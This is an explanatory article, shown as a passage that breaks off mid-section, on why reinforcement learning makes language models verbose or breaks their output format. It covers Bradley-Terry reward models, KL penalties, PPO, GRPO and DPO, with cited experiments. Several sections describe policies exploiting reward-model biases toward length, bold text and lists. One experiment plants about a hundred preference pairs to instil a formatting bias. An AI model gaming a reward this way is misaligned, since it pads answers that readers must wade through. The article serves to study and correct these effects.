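# Format collapse and verbosity in language models aligned with reinforcement learning

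## How reinforcement learning shapes a model's answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes. The model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use the method to make chatbots more helpful and to make models better at mathematics, programming and operating software tools. Two of its side effects mainly concern the form of answers, which often grow longer than they need to be and sometimes lose the structure that a task requires.

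The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the growth in answer length with two replies to someone who wants to sleep better. An early language model's reply is a single sentence that advises keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The other reply has headings, numbered steps, bullet points and a closing rule of thumb. Lambert presents the long reply as the richer one, and it does contain new advice, such as getting some morning light. However, its headings and restated tips add no information to the short reply. They are examples of verbosity, which is length that adds nothing to an answer's correctness or usefulness.

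Reinforcement learning can break the structure of a model's output, and the failure is easy to spot in tool use. A model uses a tool, such as a search engine, by writing a request in an exact notation that a program then reads. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on such tasks. A correct request had an opening marker, the tool's name and arguments, a closing marker, and a marker to end the message. Late in training, the model mostly wrote the opening marker followed immediately by the end-of-message marker, which left the program with no tool call to run.

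### From predicting text to earning a reward

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In their first stage of training, called pretraining, they learn to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the weekday on which 2009 began.

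Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on example conversations with good answers. From these it picks up the question-and-answer format and the special tokens that mark where a message or tool call begins and ends. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the standard recipe with roughly 10,000 such examples, by Lambert's account. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million.

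SFT provides a right token at every position, but the reinforcement learning that follows usually scores the complete answer. The training signal therefore shows that one answer beat another without showing which words were responsible. If the winning answers happen to be long, training reinforces their length along with everything else in them. Current recipes are more elaborate, and several developers now train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then teach a single final model to imitate them all, but the basic signal is still a score on something the model wrote.

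### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of the algorithms, give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

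$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers either answer. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula does not include people's reasons for preferring an answer. If people tend to choose thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, the reward model can fit the data partly by rewarding length. There is good evidence that reward models do this. The choices are also noisy. In two early RLHF projects, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

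A verifiable reward replaces the network with a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. In *Echo Chamber*, for instance, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem and 0 for anything else. With such a program, a wrong answer can't score higher by being long. But the program has to find the answer before it can check it, so the reward also depends on format. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a model to answer questions from documents and scored the text inside a pair of answer tags from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the right answer. Missing or broken tags incurred a 2-point penalty, regardless of the text's content.

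### What the training aims at

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$. It is a probability distribution over the answers $y$ that the model might give to a prompt $x$. The simplest aim is to maximize the average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy under this aim puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie for the top, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring answer reduces the average. The paper calls this distribution collapse.

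The collapse would occur even with a better search or a better reward. The argument applies even to a policy that has already tried every possible answer. If the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the objective would still favour repeating the one best answer forever. Korbak and colleagues list cases in practice, from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

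Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution over outputs is useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because the single most likely output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples. They partly accept the fair objection that somebody who wants a translation needs only the best one.

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

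$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. This objective has an exact optimum:

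$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and rearrange, which gives $J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In words: start from how likely the reference model was to give each answer, then multiply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

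They also held that the penalty avoids distribution collapse, but it does so only if it is strong enough. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compared two answers to which the reference model gives equal probability. At the optimum, the answer with the higher reward is $\exp(\Delta R/\beta)$ times as likely as the other, where $\Delta R$ is the gap in reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the gap is 0.1, the higher-reward answer is 2.7 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$, and more than $10^{43}$ times as likely with $\beta = 0.001$, a value in common use. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that the reward term creates the pressure to collapse and the KL term only opposes it.

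If a reward model scores a padded answer a tenth of a point higher than an equally good short one, and the KL penalty is weak, the optimal policy almost never produces the short answer.

With a pass-or-fail reward, by contrast, all correct answers score the same, so the optimal policy keeps the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. Correct long answers don't become more likely relative to correct short ones. If answers get longer anyway, either long answers were correct more often to begin with, or the algorithm isn't reaching its optimum.

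The broken tool call is harder to explain this way. In one of Dou's runs, every sampled answer eventually had broken tags and scored −2, the lowest possible score. A policy that maximises this objective would not produce such answers, with or without a penalty. Something must have gone wrong during optimisation, so explaining the failure requires looking at the details of the algorithms.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

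Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the algorithm of early RLHF. The policy writes a batch of answers, and a separate network called the critic estimates, from each partial answer, how well the whole will turn out. Comparing those estimates with the actual score gives each token $t$ an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, but only within limits. With $r_t$ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, it maximises

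$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],$$

so the policy gains nothing by pushing the ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours.

The critic is typically about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

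$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If one answer in four is correct, and the reward is 1 or 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the marker that closes a tool call gets as much credit as the reasoning that led to it. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. GRPO's usual loss also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which affects how long answers become.

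Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. It relies on the fact that the formula for $\pi^*$ also runs backwards: given a policy, one can solve for the reward that would make it optimal, which is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, leaving a loss that can train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

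$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Strictly speaking, DPO isn't reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't generate answers during training. But its objective has the same optimum, and it learns from the same human choices, including any preference they show for longer answers.

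### Four failures that are easy to confuse

"Format collapse" has no settled definition. Its most useful meaning is the loss, during training, of the output structure that a task requires, often until a program can parse almost none of the output. *Better Call Reward* (2026) uses the term for a legal-reasoning model whose share of answers in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9% under GRPO. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), on search agents, ties it to instability around the token that opens the model's reasoning. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) uses it for something unrelated to training, in which one model, Gemini Flash, followed a long list of instructions much less well when the list was given as prose or a table instead of plain text. Hao and colleagues use "structural collapse" for something that most readers would call format collapse.

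Even the cases that fit the definition differ a lot. Hao's model ended up repeating a nearly empty message. Dou's produced garbled text of very high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over a great many tokens. The legal model had both of the failures described at the start. Its reward favored longer outputs, and its average output grew from 136 tokens to about 250 under a limit of 256, so an answer placed at the end could be cut off. *Better Call Reward* leaves open whether the model had learned to avoid answering or reached the limit first. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, against 55.6% before training, but with only about 35 such answers, this is weak evidence that it kept its legal skill.

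During reinforcement learning, a model can gradually become less likely to follow users' formatting requests, such as three bullet points or no headings. This decline is hard to notice because the answers remain fluent and no program crashes. It differs from format collapse, in which the model loses the structure that the training task itself requires.

A model can also narrow to one format while getting better at its task. Zhao and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on several sets of mathematics solutions, each in a recognisable style, some written as code and some as ordinary prose, and then applied PPO. Within a single pass through the training problems, a model of 150 million parameters came to use one code style almost exclusively, and its accuracy rose sharply at the same time. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the prose solutions at about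 the same accuracy.

The model usually converged on the most accurate format, but not always. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of a competing code style in the pretraining data, the model converged on that style, even though the style was less accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell.

General loss of diversity is broader still and can occur without affecting format. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) diagnoses it using the policy's entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which falls as the policy concentrates on fewer answers. In the 150-million-parameter run, accuracy on a single try rose, but the chance that at least one of 64 tries was right fell slightly towards the end. The policy's answers had become more reliable but less varied, and their format was fine. Dou's garbled model, by contrast, had high entropy and no usable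 format, so measuring diversity is a poor way to detect format collapse.

Measures of length need to separate a model's reasoning from its visible answer, since a single token count combines them. Many current models write out their reasoning between special markers before they answer, and products often hide that part from the user. Longer reasoning takes more time and money but may improve accuracy, and nobody has to read it, whereas a longer visible answer takes more of the reader's attention.

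*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports two kinds of growth in output length during reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. When the required format consisted only of a pair of reasoning markers, the model appended endless garbled text after its answer, and length rose sharply while the reward stayed flat. Outputs also kept lengthening on problems the model could already solve. Both appear as a rising line on a chart of output length, so telling whether the extra tokens are reasoning, padding or noise requires reading the outputs.

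## How learned rewards come to favour long and heavily formatted answers

When the reward comes from people's choices, most of the extra length appears in the visible answer. The reward is the main cause. People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one, the reward model learns to use length as a shortcut for predicting their choices, and the policy then develops a much stronger bias towards length than people showed.

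### From a slight preference to a long answer

The preference for longer answers in the data is small. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the preferred answer was also the longer one in three collections of paired answers. In WebGPT, where people judged answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 59.6% in Stack, which uses StackExchange users' votes on answers to technical questions, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote one reply meant to be good and one meant to be worse.

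In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the human preference for long answers to the difficulty of judging them, since complicated answers are hard to check and length looks like thoroughness.

Length is an easier cue for a reward model than accuracy, because judging accuracy takes knowledge. More than half of the time, a model that always scores the longer answer higher will correctly predict which answer people prefer.

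Suppose, to take an invented case, that a reward model has learned to add 0.002 points per token. Two equally good answers to a question run to 100 and 300 tokens, so the longer one scores 0.4 points more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.4 is a prediction that 60% of people would choose the longer answer, close to the actual figure for Stack. Now train a policy on this reward with a KL coefficient of 0.1. At the optimum, the reward multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

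$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.002 \times 200}{0.1}\right) = e^{4} \approx 55.$$

The optimal policy gives the longer answer 98% of the time if the reference model gave the two answers equally often, and 86% of the time if the reference model gave the longer one only 10% of the time.

The reward model in this example could be accurate. If 60% of people prefer the longer answer, a lead of 0.4 is the correct score, and all the exaggeration comes from the policy step. The optimum takes the odds at which people chose the longer answer and raises them to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that started even would favour the longer answer 60 to 40, as people do. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would use the tenth power of those odds. At that $\beta$, even a reward model that had learned only WebGPT's 55.7% would produce odds of about 10 to 1.

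The scale of the reward matters as much as $\beta$, because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore still train quite different policies. Real training runs also stop short of the optimum. The factor of 55 therefore shows how strong the pull towards length can be, but doesn't predict how long answers will get.

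### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues started from supervised fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters, trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, and applied PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They capped answers at about 256 tokens, so answers on WebGPT and Stack might otherwise have grown longer.

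One of the WebGPT questions was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences that covered discomfort, the danger of falling, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

The reward also rose, but longer answers scored higher anyway, so the researchers needed to separate the gain due to length from the rest. They sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. The gain that remained at equal length, which can't be due to length, made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

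The WebGPT figure should be read with caution, because few answers from before PPO were as long as those from after it, which leaves little to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was still low, at 15%. Stack's high figure may partly reflect the cap, which left the policy little room to gain reward by lengthening answers that were already long before training.

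Then the researchers dropped the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer hits a target length $L$. They set the target at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Against the model from before PPO, the length-trained policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO with the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%. A formula that takes no account of what an answer says had done about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

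Singhal and colleagues judged these comparisons with simulated annotators, a set of prompted OpenAI models that may themselves favour long answers. Another of their experiments suggests that the annotators weren't just counting words. When they drew eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. When they removed the KL penalty from the length-only training, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. They guess that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to its starting point becomes more descriptive.

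### Seven attempts to prevent it

Singhal and colleagues made four changes to PPO. They tripled the KL coefficient to 0.12, rescaled the reward using a running average and standard deviation, and added a penalty that grows with answer length. They also replaced any sampled answer above a length limit with another from the same batch, so that PPO never reinforced answers over the limit.

The other three changes affected the reward model's training data. The researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. They added random pairings, in which an answer to the question asked beats a good answer to a different one. They also tried confidence filtering, training on about half of the pairs, selected by how confidently an earlier reward model had scored them.

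The table gives the average answer length in tokens and, in brackets, the win rate against standard PPO.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled reward | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 72 (44%) |
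| Long answers replaced | 127 (48%) | training failed | training failed |
| Balanced data | no result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Random pairing | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Confidence filtering | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

On WebGPT, rescaling the reward cut answer length by nearly half and lowered the win rate by only about one point. On RLCD, every change to PPO lowered the win rate by 6 to 9 points. All the PPO variants that trained successfully still wrote longer answers than the original model and reached a lower reward than standard PPO. In the failed runs the reward never rose, which the researchers took as a sign of how heavily PPO had relied on length to raise it.

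Changing PPO had a limited effect because the reward models themselves favoured length. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. Balancing the WebGPT data lowered the correlation to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Random pairing roughly halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, so the data contained something to learn besides length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

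Balancing Stack gave the best result. Its reward model was less accurate than the standard one (61.9% against 70%), but the policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. The simulated judges probably favour longer answers, so a win with shorter ones is more convincing than most of the other wins in the table.

To see why the shortcut persists, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded how far each preferred answer outscored its rival. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned very little from them. In the few pairs with a large difference, the model usually gave the longer answer the higher score, whether or not it was the preferred one. The model seems to have learned mostly from a small group of easy pairs.

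Two side experiments help to locate the cause. In the first, the researchers trained a reward model to recognise harmless answers instead of helpful ones. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a brief refusal is usually harmless. PPO on that reward didn't lengthen answers at all, which suggests that PPO alone doesn't cause the growth. In the second, they replaced PPO and the reward model with DPO, and answers on WebGPT still grew from 100 to 164 tokens.

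These results all come from small models of early 2023 and from reward models that were often wrong. Singhal and colleagues also trained larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, but these were only slightly more accurate. The exact percentages are probably a poor guide to current chatbots, but comparing rewards at equal length is still a good way to find out what a policy has learned.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

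Length is the easiest feature to count, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined six others in *From Lists to Emojis*: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gap for bold text was much wider when OpenAI's GPT-4 judged answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with bold text in 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the rejected ones.

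Counts like these can mislead, because better models may happen to use more formatting. So Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern, removed only that pattern, and had GPT-4 and several openly available preference models choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern. An unbiased evaluator would choose the formatted version about half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of five evaluators chose the formatted version, with ties counted as half a win.

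| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

Almost every evaluator preferred bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. FsfairX rejected the version with emojis 85% of the time, and its training data had emojis slightly more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones (0.61% against 0.49%). The direction of the bias seems to come from the training data, even when the difference there is tiny. Other researchers retrained FsfairX to remove several known biases, producing OffsetBias. Formatting was not one of those biases, and the preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

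Formatting could also reverse a judgement about content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow gave the same correct result, and GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous one higher. After the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 ranked that one higher.

Very little data was enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues took a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, deleted every example with the pattern they were studying, and then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same text without it. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, or roughly 100 pairs, raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.14% had a slight effect, but 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to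 88%.

These conditions were unusually favourable to the planted examples because the deletions had left no pairs in which a list lost. Ordinary preference data contains many lists among both the preferred and the rejected answers, so a hundred or so planted pairs would probably matter less there. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a formatting preference from a part of the data too small to notice in the averages.

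Optimising against these reward models then carried their biases into the answers. The simplest method, best-of-$n$ sampling, requires no training. The model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Using a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, Zhang and colleagues found that raising $n$ from 1 to 256 increased the share of chosen answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

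Training had a larger effect. The starting model for this experiment used bold text in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. DPO on a single batch of scored answers raised these figures to 4.2% and 44.8%. From the same start, PPO raised them to 22.7% and 46.9%, and three rounds of DPO, each on newly written answers, raised them to 26.9% and 55.6%. Both versions of DPO used the same number of reward-model scores, so the difference between them came from the repetition. Once a policy writes slightly more bold text, its next batch of answers contains more of it for the reward model to reward.

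Frequent bolding can also arise without planted examples. Zhang and colleagues tested a publicly released model that began from the same starting point and was trained with an ordinary reward model, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

The same causes thus apply to length, lists and bold text. Preferred answers have the feature slightly more often, the reward model can detect it easily, and the policy can add it to an answer on any subject. *SteerRM* (2026) offers some evidence that formatting is easy to detect. It reports that reward models represent formatting cues, such as the asterisks around bold text, in their early layers, and that largely the same internal features work across different models. Adding a pair of asterisks is also very easy for the policy, while making an answer more accurate may require knowledge that the policy doesn't have.

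Emojis probably have a different source from lists. The Arena voters showed little preference for emojis, but GPT-4 showed a strong one, so a policy seems more likely to learn to use them when an AI model has labelled the preference data.

### When the longer answer is better

People may have good reasons for choosing longer answers, since a fuller explanation is often more useful. A reward that ignored length completely would misjudge those cases. Lamparth and colleagues accept that features such as length carry some information about quality. When they penalised length during training, the policy's answers to open-ended factual questions became overconfident and less accurate.

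In one of Singhal and colleagues' samples, the model is asked which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, it wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but it also went through the other options in a long paragraph, which made the answer much longer than it needed to be.

For lists, the objection has direct support. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models they tested strongly preferred the versions with lists, but so did the people, and the models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases. So a policy that answers simple questions with bullet points is, to a fair extent, giving people what they choose.

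Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. The reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half of the time on vagueness and jargon. The result for length is harder to interpret because the rewriting sometimes added substance as well as words. In the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also recommends half an hour of jogging or cycling a day.

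A policy can favour long answers too heavily even if people are right whenever they choose the longer one. In the invented case above, 40% of people preferred the short answer, but the optimal policy gave it only 2% of the time. The link between length and quality also comes from answers that people or models wrote before anyone was rewarding length. A policy under training can write longer answers without including the extra information that length used to indicate.

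### Whether current reward models still have the bias

A fair test of length bias has to vary length while holding correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer to each problem with a correct one, both of fairly ordinary length, and had a language model lengthen the correct one from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer higher than the wrong one equally often before and after the lengthening.

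None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was its normal length, but often chose that answer once it was lengthened. Several newer models scored the correct answer lower when it was lengthened, sometimes below a short wrong answer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

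Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to the same prompt, much as Singhal and colleagues did in 2023. Its average size was 0.10, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the older study. The prompts and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the crude form of the bias has become much weaker.

Other tests are less encouraging, especially when formatting is involved. RM-Bench, a benchmark of answers whose correctness is known, includes each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark's Hard section always pairs a correct answer with a wrong one in a richer style (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on this section in *BiasReducer*. The models chose the correct answer 52.5% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected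 by chance, and the best reached 60%.

Liu and colleagues also assembled Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter, plainer answer. The reward models matched those preferences only 33% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem because the set leaves out all the votes in which people preferred the longer answer, so even a reward model that gave length the same weight as people do would score badly. The RM-Bench result doesn't have this flaw, since correctness there doesn't depend on a vote.

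The two groups' results seem to conflict for one family of reward models, Skywork's second series. In Fein and colleagues' test, these models were among the newer ones. In Liu and colleagues' test, a small model from the series scored the longer, more formatted chat answer higher 77% of the time. The findings could both be right, because a mathematics solution padded to nearly three times its length is an obvious target for a developer trying to remove length bias, while a chat answer with headings and more detail looks much like a better answer.

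The remaining bias is still enough to change a policy. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on a 2024 reward model that had done worst of the five on both RM-Bench and the Arena votes. Average answer length grew from 274 to 331 words. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, the score for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while the score for quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Training with an edited version of the same reward model produced answers that averaged 285 words and scored 4.53 for quality, so the policy didn't need the extra length to improve.

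## How the training objective itself lengthens answers

Answers can grow longer even when the reward ignores length. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a correct solution of 200 tokens the same score as one of 2,000. Yet when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with such rewards, its outputs lengthened throughout the run. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check its own work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that some of the growth came from a division in the GRPO loss. The extra length in this research is mostly reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

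### How GRPO weights long and short answers

Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO maximises the average, over the $G$ answers to each prompt, of

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y_i$, $r_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio of its $t$-th token, as in PPO, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the answer's advantage. The factor $1/|y_i|$ gives every answer the same total weight, however long it is. Each token of a long answer therefore counts for less than each token of a short one.

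Suppose the model writes four answers to a question and gets two of them right. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. GRPO divides each advantage by the answer's length, so it penalises a wrong answer of 100 tokens by 0.01 per token and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens by 0.001 per token. It also reinforces each token of a correct answer ten times as strongly when the answer has 100 tokens as when it has 1,000. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer and correct ones shorter.

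According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), high accuracy leads to shorter outputs and low accuracy to longer ones. In GRPO, though, this dependence is weaker than it sounds, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38, so the positive and negative advantages still balance. When correct and wrong answers have the same spread of lengths, the tendencies toward shorter and longer outputs should roughly cancel in the average length, whatever the accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues also judge that the bias has little impact in GRPO.

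Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides each answer's summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of by the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs grew longer under both losses while the reward was rising quickly. When the reward's rise slowed, GRPO's outputs kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's,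 and its accuracy was about the same. Dr. GRPO also makes a second change to the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by length. The early growth needs another explanation, since it happened under both losses.

PPO's objective adds up the terms for all the tokens without dividing by the length of the answer. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, do divide by length, as GRPO's loss does. They suspect that programmers carried this unintended division over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Some earlier studies that used PPO also reported that outputs grew during training, but their code contained the same division, so their results don't rule it out as a cause of longer answers under GRPO.

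### Whether wrong answers drive the growth

If the division is responsible, the growth should come mainly from training on wrong answers. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two simpler methods. One fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, and the other also lowered the probability of its wrong ones.

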